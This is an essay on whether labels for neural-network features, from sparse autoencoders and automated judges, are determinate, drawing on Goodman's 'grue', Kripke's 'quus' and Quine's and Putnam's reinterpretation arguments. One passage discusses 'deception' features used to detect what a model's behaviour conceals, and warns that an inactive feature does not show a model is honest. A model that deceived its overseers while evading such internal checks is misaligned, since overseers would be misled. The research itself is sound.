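# Indeterminacy in labelling the internal features of neural networks, and the role of natural properties

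## Features, labels and the question of indeterminacy

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internals. Much of this work is labelling. A researcher picks out a pattern of activity inside a network, looks for what triggers it, and describes it in ordinary words such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". For any such description, there are competing descriptions that fit the same evidence, some of them very strange. The question of indeterminacy is whether anything makes the ordinary description correct and the strange ones wrong. Some philosophers answer such questions with a theory of natural properties, meaning properties that mark real similarities rather than arbitrary groupings. On such a theory, naturalness comes in degrees, and the colour green is more natural than a category made up of some green things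 and some blue ones.

### Activations, directions and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes on a single number, its activation. For a given input, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

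Suppose a small image classifier sorts blueberries, which are green before they ripen and blue afterwards. It receives a patch of colour from a photograph and has one hidden unit, whose activation is high for green patches and zero for blue ones. When the activation is high, the classifier prints "unripe". Almost anyone who inspected the network would label the hidden unit "green".

Single units in large networks tend to be polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field. Researchers therefore often look for directions in the activation space. A direction assigns a number to each unit, and the network's activity along it is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by that unit's number. A feature is a pattern in a network's internal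 activity, often such a direction, that interpreters treat as a single item standing for something.

One way to find a direction is to start from a concept and train a probe. In an example from Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a researcher runs pictures of cats and of other things through a network, then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using only their activations. If the classifier is linear, its weights give a direction. Probes find only what the researcher already thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues add that probes detect correlations, so a probe can succeed on activations that have no influence on the output.

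A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept in advance. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their reconstruction of *x*, in slightly simplified notation, is

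$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th direction in the dictionary, *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the strength of its activity, and the SAE learns all the other quantities. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that most of the *f<sub>i</sub>* are zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two. The largest dictionary held about 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the 34 million directions were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

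### How a feature gets its label

An SAE yields a numbered list of unlabelled feature directions. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues named it after the bridge.

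They then tested the name in two ways. They first tested its specificity, which is whether the bridge is reliably present when the feature is active. Another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, graded about a thousand activating inputs against the description. Inputs that activated the feature strongly fitted the description closely. As the activation weakened, the inputs fitted less well and began to include other San Francisco landmarks. In the second test, the researchers set the feature's activation by hand and observed the effect on the output. When they turned it up, as Chalmers recounts, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty measuring the converse of specificity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the bridge comes up.

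Since then the procedure has become routine, and language models commonly do both the describing and the testing. In the protocol of *DLM-Scope* (2026), a judge model reads excerpts that mark the places where a feature fired strongly, and writes a short explanation. It then receives unmarked excerpts and predicts which of them activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score for such a test as

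$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

which is the share of *M* fresh sequences on which the judge's prediction ŷ matches what the feature did. A score of 0.9 means that the description allowed the judge to call nine sequences in ten correctly.

Researchers vary the standard procedure to make the test harder. The examples that activate a feature most strongly may not show what it does at lower strengths, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds five examples from each quarter of the activation range. It also has a different model make the predictions, and some of its test excerpts activate a feature with a similar direction but not the feature being tested. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits descriptions to 20 words and tests how well they predict both whether the feature activates and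 how strongly. For image models, the standard first step is the same but uses images instead of text, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes. One variant blacks out the regions where the feature is inactive.

A high score supports a label only over the range of inputs in the test. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which human annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an early language model, very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. They also report that researchers have found plausible descriptions for arbitrarily chosen directions by looking at their top examples, which weakens the case for treating a plausible description as a sign that a direction matters. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that the features in well-known demonstrations may not be typical, and that being able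 to label a feature does not show that the label captures the feature's computational role.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has caused confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on interpretability by a philosopher of cognitive science, shows influential papers switching between using the word for something inside the network, such as a curve detector, and for something in the picture, such as a curve. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal pattern that does the representing, from the content, which is what the pattern represents. In the blueberry classifier, the vehicle is the hidden unit's activation and the content, if the obvious label is right, is green.

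Deciding which internal patterns are the vehicles is itself hard. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use "feature" for single neurons, directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary and parts of circuits. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers several definitions. One counts any function of the input, which makes a mixture of cat and car as much a feature as cat. Another counts only interpretable properties, which excludes features that nobody yet understands. A third counts the properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that a satisfying formal definition was still elusive. SAEs trained with different settings also divide the same activity more or less finely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues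 doubt that a network must have one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

Settling all of that would leave the content question open. The blueberry classifier has only one hidden unit, so there is little doubt about the vehicle, but one can still ask why that unit stands for green. Williams and colleagues ask the general question using cats as an example: what makes a representation about cats, and not about dogs or cat-shaped things? Metasemantics is the theory of what gives a word or an internal state its meaning. In Chalmers's example, it is a semantic fact that "+" means addition, and a metasemantic theory might explain that fact by how a community uses the sign. He sorts many proposals about internal states by whether they appeal to information (what the state correlates with)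 or to use (what the state brings about). Labelling practice draws on both, and they can support different labels. The blueberry unit could be labelled "green" because of what activates it, or "unripe" because of what it brings about.

What a feature represents matters a good deal when its label is "deception", because developers hope to find in a model's internal states what its outward behaviour conceals. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), which uses a close relative of the SAE, examines features with names such as "deception and perception", "secret" and "reveal", and steers them to see whether deceptive behaviour changes. Such a feature might represent an intention to deceive, or deception as a topic, as in a novel about a swindler. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, warned that knowing about lies,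 being capable of lying and actually lying are different. Someone who judges a model safe because its "deception" feature did not activate is relying on one reading of the label, which the label alone does not justify.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Suppose that every green patch shown to the blueberry classifier so far happened to be brighter than every blue one. The unit's recorded responses would then fit the label "bright" as well as they fit "green". This is a case of underdetermination, because the evidence so far does not settle which label is right, though there may be a fact that does. Showing the classifier a dark green patch and recording the unit's response would help to settle it.

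Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact settles which label is right. Its best-known source is the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's work on translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that Quine thought there is no determinate meaning to know, not merely that meanings are hard to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* gives his example of a person who professes to believe in the essential nobility of man. In some such cases, Quine thought, nothing in the person's nervous system, and therefore nothing in what the person does or would do, separates real belief from lip service, so there is no fact for a test to find.

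An undiscovered fact about the brain might decide between two interpretations of a human speaker. It is harder to appeal to undiscovered facts about an artificial network because, as Chalmers points out, researchers can know nearly all the algorithmic facts about it, including what it would do under various conditions. If two labels fit all of those facts, the choice between them may depend on the network's history and surroundings or on the properties that the labels name, or there may be no fact about which label is correct.

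### "Green" and "grue"

The standard example of a strange rival to "green" is "grue", a predicate from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument about induction. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects that argument with deep learning. Things first examined before 1 January 2030 are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue. The blueberry classifier has been given all its patches so far before that date, so every green patch was also grue and none of the blue ones was.

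If an interpreter replaces the label "green" with "grue" on the diagram of the network, the weights, activations and outputs all stay the same, because the label is part of the interpreter's description and plays no role in the computation. This change is an output-preserving relabelling, so records of the network's outputs cannot be used to distinguish the old label from the new one. "Grue" is here a deviant label, meaning one that fits the same evidence as the ordinary label but assigns a gerrymandered or unintended content.

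The network's predicted behaviour is the same under either label, but the choice of label affects whether the network has made a mistake. If a green patch is first examined in February 2030, the hidden unit will become active and the classifier will print "unripe". The unit will have represented the patch correctly if it stands for green, but incorrectly if it stands for grue, since a thing first examined that late is grue only if it is blue.

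Changing a unit's label from "green" to "grue" leaves every computation unchanged, so what, if anything, makes "green" the correct label? Must the answer say that green is a more natural property than grue? David Lewis gave natural properties a role in his theory of meaning, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* describes the dispute among commentators over how direct that role is. Other answers don't mention naturalness, but it is hard to tell whether they assume it. For instance, saying that the unit stands for green because the classifier learned its task from green patches already picks green over grue, since those patches were all grue as well.

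## Labels that fit every input examined

### Goodman's new riddle

Goodman set out his riddle about induction, the practice of reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People who have examined many emeralds and found them all green conclude that all emeralds are green. But every green emerald examined before 1 January 2030 is also grue, so the same observations fit the claim that all emeralds are grue. Anyone who accepted that claim would expect emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. No emerald has to change colour. An emerald that a jeweller first examined in 2027 stays both green and grue, because the definition depends on when someone first examined it.

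Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out that part of this was old. David Hume had already observed that bread has always nourished people and that this does not guarantee that it always will. The new part was Goodman's reply to an obvious objection, which is that "grue" is a trick because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. Goodman introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if first examined before the date *t* and green otherwise. Each pair of words can then serve to define the other:

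| Word | Applies to things first examined before *t* if they are | Applies to all other things if they are |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

For someone who learned "grue" and "bleen" first, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The same problem arises if one says that green things really are alike and grue things are not, because that speaker can have a word for likeness too, by which a grue thing examined in 2027 is like a grue thing examined in 2031. As long as the symmetry holds, any formal advantage one claims for "green" has a counterpart for "grue".

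Norton thinks the symmetry proves less than it seems to. If it covers everything that anyone can state, then "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" may be two wordings of one fact, much as two coordinate systems can describe one space, so there is no choice to make between them. If it does not cover everything, some further fact distinguishes the two, and an account of induction can use that fact. On this view the riddle defeats only accounts that allow generalisation from every predicate. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, reports that after seventy years no solution has won wide acceptance and that many philosophers doubt that one exists. Scorzato proposes comparing the complexity of theories only once it is clear which quantities scientists can measure directly.

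### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke built a parallel case about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a person who has done many sums but never one with a number as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person always meant quus by "+", so the answer that fits their earlier meaning is 5. Every past sum is consistent with this, since plus and quus agree on all of them.

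Goodman's riddle is mainly about what to expect, such as whether the next emerald will be green or blue. In Kripke's case, everyone may know that the person will say 125, and the dispute is over whether 125 is the correct answer given what the person meant. A dispute about labels is closer to Kripke's quus case, because the interpreter of a neural network can often find out what a unit will do and still have to decide what it stands for.

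Kripke makes two objections to the natural reply to the sceptic, which is that the person meant plus because they were disposed all along to answer 125. First, a person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, whereas plus has an answer for every pair of numbers. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If a person's dispositions fixed what they meant, a systematic mistake would count as a correct answer for a different function. Kripke extends the point to calculating machines. A machine can break down, and whether an odd output counts as a breakdown depends on which function the machine was supposed to compute. Its designer may know which function that is, but the machine's behaviour alone does not settle it.

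### Two thousand patches

The blueberry classifier gives a numerical example of both problems. Suppose researchers give it 1,000 patches before 1 January 2030, 600 green and 400 blue. The hidden unit is active on the green patches and inactive on the blue ones. A judge scores each label in the usual way, by using it to predict whether the unit is active on each patch. The judge gets all 1,000 predictions right with either "green" or "grue", because the two labels cover the same patches before that date.

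The researchers then give the classifier another 1,000 patches, first examined after that date, in the same proportions. The hidden unit receives colour values but no date, and its weights have not changed, so it is again active on the 600 green patches. A judge given the label "green" again gets every prediction right. A judge who takes "grue" to mean that the unit is active on all grue things and nothing else will expect it to be active on the 400 blue patches, which are grue, and inactive on the 600 green ones, which are not, and so will get every prediction wrong. Across all 2,000 patches, "green" scores 100 per cent and "grue" scores 50 per cent.

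The wiring diagram shows that no information about dates reaches the hidden unit, so a patch with the same colour values will produce the same activation in 2031 as in 2027. We can know this before 2030, and it is the kind of fact Norton has in mind, one that distinguishes the two descriptions in ordinary circumstances.

An interpreter can hold on to "grue", however, by using it to describe the unit's content. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high still stands for temperature, and gets it wrong. In the same way, a unit that stood for grue would be wrong about the green patch from February 2030, and about every other patch first examined from that year on:

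| Patches | Unit active on | Errors if the unit stands for green | Errors if the unit stands for grue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 first examined before *t* | 600 green | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 first examined after *t* | 600 green | 0 | 1,000 (600 false alarms, 400 misses) |

The word "grue" therefore gives rise to two different rivals to "green". The first, "the unit is active on grue things", is a prediction about activations, and someone can make and run an input that will refute it. The second, "the unit stands for grue", fits every activation on every input exactly as well as "the unit stands for green" does. The two "stands for" claims differ only in which activations count as errors, so testing more patches would not help an interpreter choose between them. The interpreter needs a standard of error, a principle for when an activation counts as a mistake.

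Choosing the label on which the unit makes the fewest errors gives the desired result here, with no errors for "green" and 1,000 for "grue", but this rule implies that no unit could ever make a mistake. Suppose that 30 of the green patches were in deep shadow and the unit was inactive on them. The unit made 30 errors if it stands for "green" and none if it stands for "green and not in deep shadow", so the rule selects the second label. It will always select a label tailored to whatever the unit does, a difficulty related to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. The rule could allow a few errors in exchange for a more sensible label, but it would then need an account of what makes "green" more sensible than "green and not in deep shadow". A theory of natural properties is one such account.

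A different proposal takes the standard from the classifier's purpose. Its developers wanted it to pick out unripe berries. A green berry photographed in February 2030 will be unripe, so "unripe" will be the right output, and the unit will have helped to produce it. This standard is reasonable for a device built for a job, but it moves the sceptic's question from the machine to its designers, as with Kripke's calculator. The developers' instructions, like the training patches, all date from before 2030, so the sceptic can ask what made them about unripe berries rather than some grue-like substitute.

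### Apparent meanings that changed with the dataset

In practice, interpretability researchers have mostly dealt with rival labels that predict different activations, and their record of testing these labels is poor. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported the case of BERT, whose directions seemed to change meaning with the dataset, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a sample of online novels. For a given neuron in the final layer, they read the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

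Neuron 221 is their main example. On the Quora data, the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meanings of songs, including songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. On one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. On the novels, they were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only the Quora data would have had good reason to label the neuron "song titles", but that label would have failed on the other collections.

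Two annotators looked for patterns in the top sentences of 25 randomly chosen neurons, without knowing whether they were reading top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neuron cases, compared with 14 per cent for sets of random sentences. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The rate for randomly chosen directions was 82 per cent, about the same as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the collections, each of which occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and partly to similar sentences lying close together in that space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one collection are therefore likely to be close together, and so to have something in common.

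They distinguish concepts whose direction holds throughout the space from what they call dataset-level concepts, whose direction is meaningful only in the region occupied by one collection. A label for neuron 221 that covered all the results would have to read something like "song meanings if the sentence is from Quora, dated events if it is from Wikipedia, taking things out if it is from a novel". This label has the form of "grue", with the source of the sentence in place of the date, and it fits the three sets of top sentences better than any simple label does. Most people would take this as evidence that the neuron stands for none of these things. That judgement is sensible, but it assumes that the three topics do not belong together.

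Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed another weakness of top examples in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an audit of labels that GPT-4 had written for some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had published each label with a score based on how well GPT-4 could use it to simulate the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of 0.8 or more. For each label, they put words and phrases that it covered into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

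Precision, the share of strings covered by the label on which the neuron was active, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating strings that the label covered, averaged 0.50. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about shopping for groceries. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 and correlated slightly negatively with the published score. The labels were much better than labels assigned at random, which had an F1 of zero, but a high published score did not mean that a label was accurate.

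The reason lies in how OpenAI chose the test excerpts, which were five that strongly activated the neuron and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and a labeller that writes "years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction *p* of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

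If a string occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance of detecting the wrong label is about half of one per cent, even though half of what the label covers is wrong. Researchers can fix this by sampling from what the label covers, so that half of the test cases contain "2001". This works because the label "years 2000 and 2001" implies a prediction about an input that they can produce at will.

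### "Starts with S", except for "short"

In these cases a simple label failed, but the interpreter could still hope to find a better simple one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found features for which the more accurate label is gerrymandered. They trained probes to predict the first letter of a word from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and looked for SAE features that detected the same letters. In one SAE, feature 6510 detected words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81, and an interpreter looking at its activations would very likely have labelled it "starts with S". But it was inactive on the word "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell.

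Another feature, 1085, was active instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", and its direction overlaps with the probe's direction for S about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does. But feature 1085 was about five times as active on the word, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the feature for the specific word has taken over part of the general feature's role.

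The SAE's training objective explains why this happens. Suppose that the network writes "starts with S" along a direction *s* and "short" along a direction *h*, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation vector for the word "short" is then *s* + *h*. An SAE whose dictionary contains *s* and *h* must activate both features at strength 1, and pays a penalty of 2λ under the formula that Templeton and colleagues used. If the dictionary contains *s* and the sum *s* + *h*, the SAE can activate only the second feature. That direction has a length of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is perfect in both cases. The feature for *s* now has to stay inactive on "short", which the SAE can arrange by having it read the activation vector along *s* − *h*:

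$$(s - h)\cdot s = 1, \qquad (s - h)\cdot(s + h) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The result is 1 for other words beginning with S and 0 for "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in an artificial setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the detector for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was active. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they had trained on models from other companies, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Researchers now measure absorption routinely. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists it among the metrics of SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, but excludes it from its audit on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

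The label "starts with S, except for 'short'" predicts when feature 6510 is active better than "starts with S" does, and a label listing every exception would do better still. An odd label can therefore be the accurate one, and an interpreter who rejected every odd label without considering it would mislabel this feature.

Whether the feature has made an error also depends on its label. Chanin and colleagues write that such features fail to activate where they should. If feature 6510 stands for "starts with S", it should have activated on "short" and didn't. But staying inactive was correct if it stands for "starts with S and is not 'short'". Both readings are consistent with every activation, just as "stands for green" and "stands for grue" are. The researchers judged errors against a probe trained on the actual first letters of words, a concept they chose themselves. Had they used a probe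 for "starts with S and is not 'short'", the feature would have been correct to stay inactive.

Their choice has some merit. The model can spell "short", and when the researchers removed the S component from feature 1085, that feature lost its influence on the spelling task. This is a good reason to say that the network represents "short" as beginning with S. It is less clear that feature 6510 is in error, since one could equally say that the SAE has inconveniently split the representation of the letter between two features.

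A synthetic test avoids this difficulty. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies, in a 768-dimensional space. The benchmark scores each SAE feature's precision and recall as a detector of the known feature it matches best. A miss is clearly an error in this test because the features were chosen in advance, but no such list of features is available for a trained language model.

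### Automated scores since 2025

The findings on BERT and GPT-2 XL concern old models and early labels. Automated labelling is now routine, and research has turned to the methods for evaluating labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 of these methods into one mathematical framework and checks their metrics with the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test. A good metric should give a description a lower score if it covers too few inputs or, like "Years 2000 and 2001", too many. Most of the common metrics failed at least one of the tests, including those that use top and random excerpts, as OpenAI's did, and those that use only highly activating inputs.

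*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that it is possible to do well on at least one of these tests, fuzzing, without using the label. In fuzzing, a judge model is given an excerpt with certain tokens marked and has to classify whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen examined stored results for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. The excerpts that activated a feature were 17 tokens long and centred on the point of strongest activation, so the peak was the middle token in 91.3 per cent of them. A rule that ignores the label and outputs "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that were given the labels reached 0.838.

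The stored results do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. When Chen replaced the least certain part of the reconstruction with random placement, the rule still reached 0.880. The finding shows that a figure such as 0.838 means little until one knows what a judge could score on the same items without reading anything. It does not show that the language models' verdicts were wrong, since there was no sign that they used the shortcut. Chen also built fairer items from ordinary text cut at random points. On these items, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the real label and at 0.013 when it had another feature's label. Labels therefore carry information about activations, but much less than the headline scores suggest.

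Testing a feature with descriptions borrowed from other features is a useful control, because it shows whether the feature's own description is specific to it. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies this test to models that operate robots. Judges used a description to distinguish video clips that activated a feature from clips that did not. For one feature, whose description concerned transporting an object, the score was 0.97 with its own description and 0.92 with borrowed ones, many of which also mentioned transport. Across twelve cases, the feature's own description scored higher than the borrowed ones eleven times, by an average of 0.17. Because there were so few clips per feature, the paper treats the method as sound overall but each description as a hypothesis.

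McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found the same lack of specificity in labels by human experts. A published set of 722 labelled features from two language models contained only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", was attached to 101 features in 18 different places in the models. Knowing a feature's label narrows it down, on average, to about seven candidates. McCann proves that the usual scores cannot detect this, because two features that have the same label and are active on the same test excerpts must get the same score. McCann proposes making the judge distinguish excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that activate a similar one. The label "plural nouns" would do no better than chance on this test. McCann worked only with existing human labels and did not try the remedy on machine-written labels, which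 may well be worse.

Other researchers also test labels against a feature's effect on the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automated agent that must state which contexts activate a feature and what the feature does to the output. To score the second part, the method stimulates the feature and records which tokens become more or less likely.

These improvements help us choose between labels that make different predictions. A test with harder excerpts could show that "song titles" is the wrong label for neuron 221, and it might lead to a more accurate label than "starts with S". But a score only measures how well predictions match what the network does, so it can't support "stands for green" over "stands for grue" when the two interpreters who disagree about this make the same predictions.

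### Why labellers do not write "grue"

No labelling system has been reported to propose "grue" as a label for a feature. Labellers may consider such descriptions and reject them on the evidence, or such descriptions may never come up because the labellers' vocabulary and instructions exclude them.

The instructions play a part. The expert labels in McCann's collection average three words, which leaves little room for a date and an exception. The experts evidently noticed exceptions, since 70 of the features have additional notes and more than half of those notes contain words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". Systems that keep only the short label lose that information. But the 20-word limit in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* would allow the eleven-word label "green if first examined before 1 January 2030, and otherwise blue".

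*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a more direct form of exclusion. It instructs a model that judges feature quality to reject any feature whose marked passages mix unrelated meanings or functions, even if their surroundings look similar. Suppose a unit responded to green things before 2030 and to blue things afterwards. Its examples would mix green things and blue things, and the judge would reject it before anyone asked what it stood for. A judge who had grown up with "grue" would not consider the examples mixed. The filter is useful for its purpose of finding features that people can understand, but it applies a prior view about which things belong together.

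The length of a label also depends on vocabulary. Scorzato points out that one can write any theory, however contrived, as "Ξ = 0" by inventing a symbol Ξ for the whole of it. An interpreter can likewise invent words for features. If "shless" meant "starts with S and is not 'short'", it would label feature 6510 in one word, and more accurately than "starts with S" does. A preference for short labels, or for short descriptions generally, therefore favours whatever the labeller's language already has words for.

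The claim that the blueberry unit is active on grue things conflicts with the evidence, because the unit has no access to dates. A careful labeller who had the word "grue" would still reject this claim. No such evidence counts against the claim that the unit stands for grue, and a labeller that never makes that claim is following linguistic habit.

According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Goodman tried several formal ways of ruling out "grue" and concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is its entrenchment, meaning its long record of use in classifying things and justifying conclusions. That record could be a historical accident. A language model that writes labels has learned its words from human text, so it presumably inherits their entrenchment.

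Quine offered some reassurance that the record is no accident. Evolution shaped human perception, and our ancestors did better by noticing the similarity of green things than they would have by noticing the similarity of grue things. This gives people a provisional reason to trust their sense of similarity. It does not show that other groupings are useless for prediction, and Quine expected mature sciences to stop relying on the everyday sense of similarity.

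There is even less reason to expect a neural network to group things in the same way, since it has no such ancestors. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a 2019 experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained image classifiers only on adversarial images, which are pictures altered to fool a network while looking normal to people. The classifiers still performed well on ordinary photographs, so they had evidently learned to use properties that predict what is in a picture but that people cannot see. When the researchers removed such properties from the training images, the networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. If a hidden unit responds to such a property, a labeller with a human vocabulary can offer only the nearest familiar word, and the examples that fit that word will make it look like a good label.

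## Relabelling everything at once

A single deviant label tends to clash with the ordinary labels around it. If the blueberry classifier's hidden unit stands for grue and its output still means "unripe", the classifier treats grue things as unripe, which makes little sense for a blue berry first examined in 2031. Requiring all the labels on a network to fit together can exclude a label like this. But arguments from Quine and another American philosopher, Hilary Putnam, suggest that deviant labels can still meet this requirement if someone changes every label together.

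### Moving the objects and carrying the words along

Quine's version relies on proxy functions. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite argument that nothing fixes which objects a person's words refer to. A proxy function is an explicit rule that pairs each object with another, never giving two objects the same partner. One such rule pairs each physical object with the universe minus that object. Quine then reinterprets every word to match. The name "Tabitha", which referred to a cat, now refers to the universe minus that cat, and "is a cat" is now true of anything that is the universe minus some cat. "Tabitha is a cat" is still true, and no speaker has to say anything different.

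The simplest general form uses a permutation, which is a rule π that sends each object in a collection *D* to an object in *D*, with no two going to the same place and no object left out. An ordinary interpretation *I* gives each name *a* an object *I(a)* and each predicate *P* the set *I(P)* of objects it is true of. The new interpretation is

$$I'(a) = \pi(I(a)), \qquad I'(P) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(P)\}$$

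Since π never sends two objects to the same object, *I′(a)* is in *I′(P)* exactly when *I(a)* is in *I(P)*, so the simple sentence "*a* is *P*" keeps its truth value. Words for relations work the same way, with pairs of objects instead of single ones. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because these depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Everything is *P*" also keeps its truth value, because π reaches every object in *D*, so *I′(P)* covers all of *D* exactly when *I(P)* does. Longer sentences are built by repeating these steps, so they keep their truth values too.

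Suppose that the world contains a green berry, a green leaf and a white cup, and that π sends the berry to the leaf, the leaf to the cup and the cup to the berry:

| Word | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Berry" | the berry | the leaf |
| "Leaf" | the leaf | the cup |
| "Cup" | the cup | the berry |
| "green" | true of the berry and the leaf | true of the leaf and the cup |

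"Leaf is green" is still true, because "Leaf" now refers to the cup and "green" is now true of the cup. "Cup is green" is still false, and "exactly two things are green" is still true. The changes to the names and the predicate cancel out.

So far, the new interpretation preserves truth values only as things actually are, but meaning also concerns what would be true if things were different. If the leaf had turned brown, "Leaf is green" would be false on the ordinary interpretation. It would still be true on the new interpretation if "green" applied to the leaf and the cup whatever happened. The solution is to apply the rule separately in each possible situation, so that "green" is true of whatever follows a green thing in the cycle. With a brown leaf, only the berry is green in the ordinary sense, so the new "green" is true only of the leaf. "Leaf is green" is then false on both interpretations.

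Putnam's best-known example, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), also covers all possible situations. He reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" by giving "cat" and "mat" new meanings that depend on the circumstances. Where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, as in the actual world, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words apply to cats and mats as usual. In all other situations, they apply to things, such as quarks, that make the sentence false. The sentence is then true in exactly the same situations as before, although "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam did not accept that reference is so indeterminate. He intended the result as a refutation of metaphysical realism, on which even a theory that passed every test could be false.

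This kind of relabelling is harder to rule out than "grue". If the blueberry unit stands for grue, it makes an error on every patch first examined after 2029. A relabelling in the manner of Quine instead pairs each patch with the rest of its photograph, so that high activation means that the rest of the photograph surrounds a green patch, rather than that the patch is green. The unit is right and wrong on exactly the same occasions under both interpretations, so we cannot choose between them by comparing numbers of errors.

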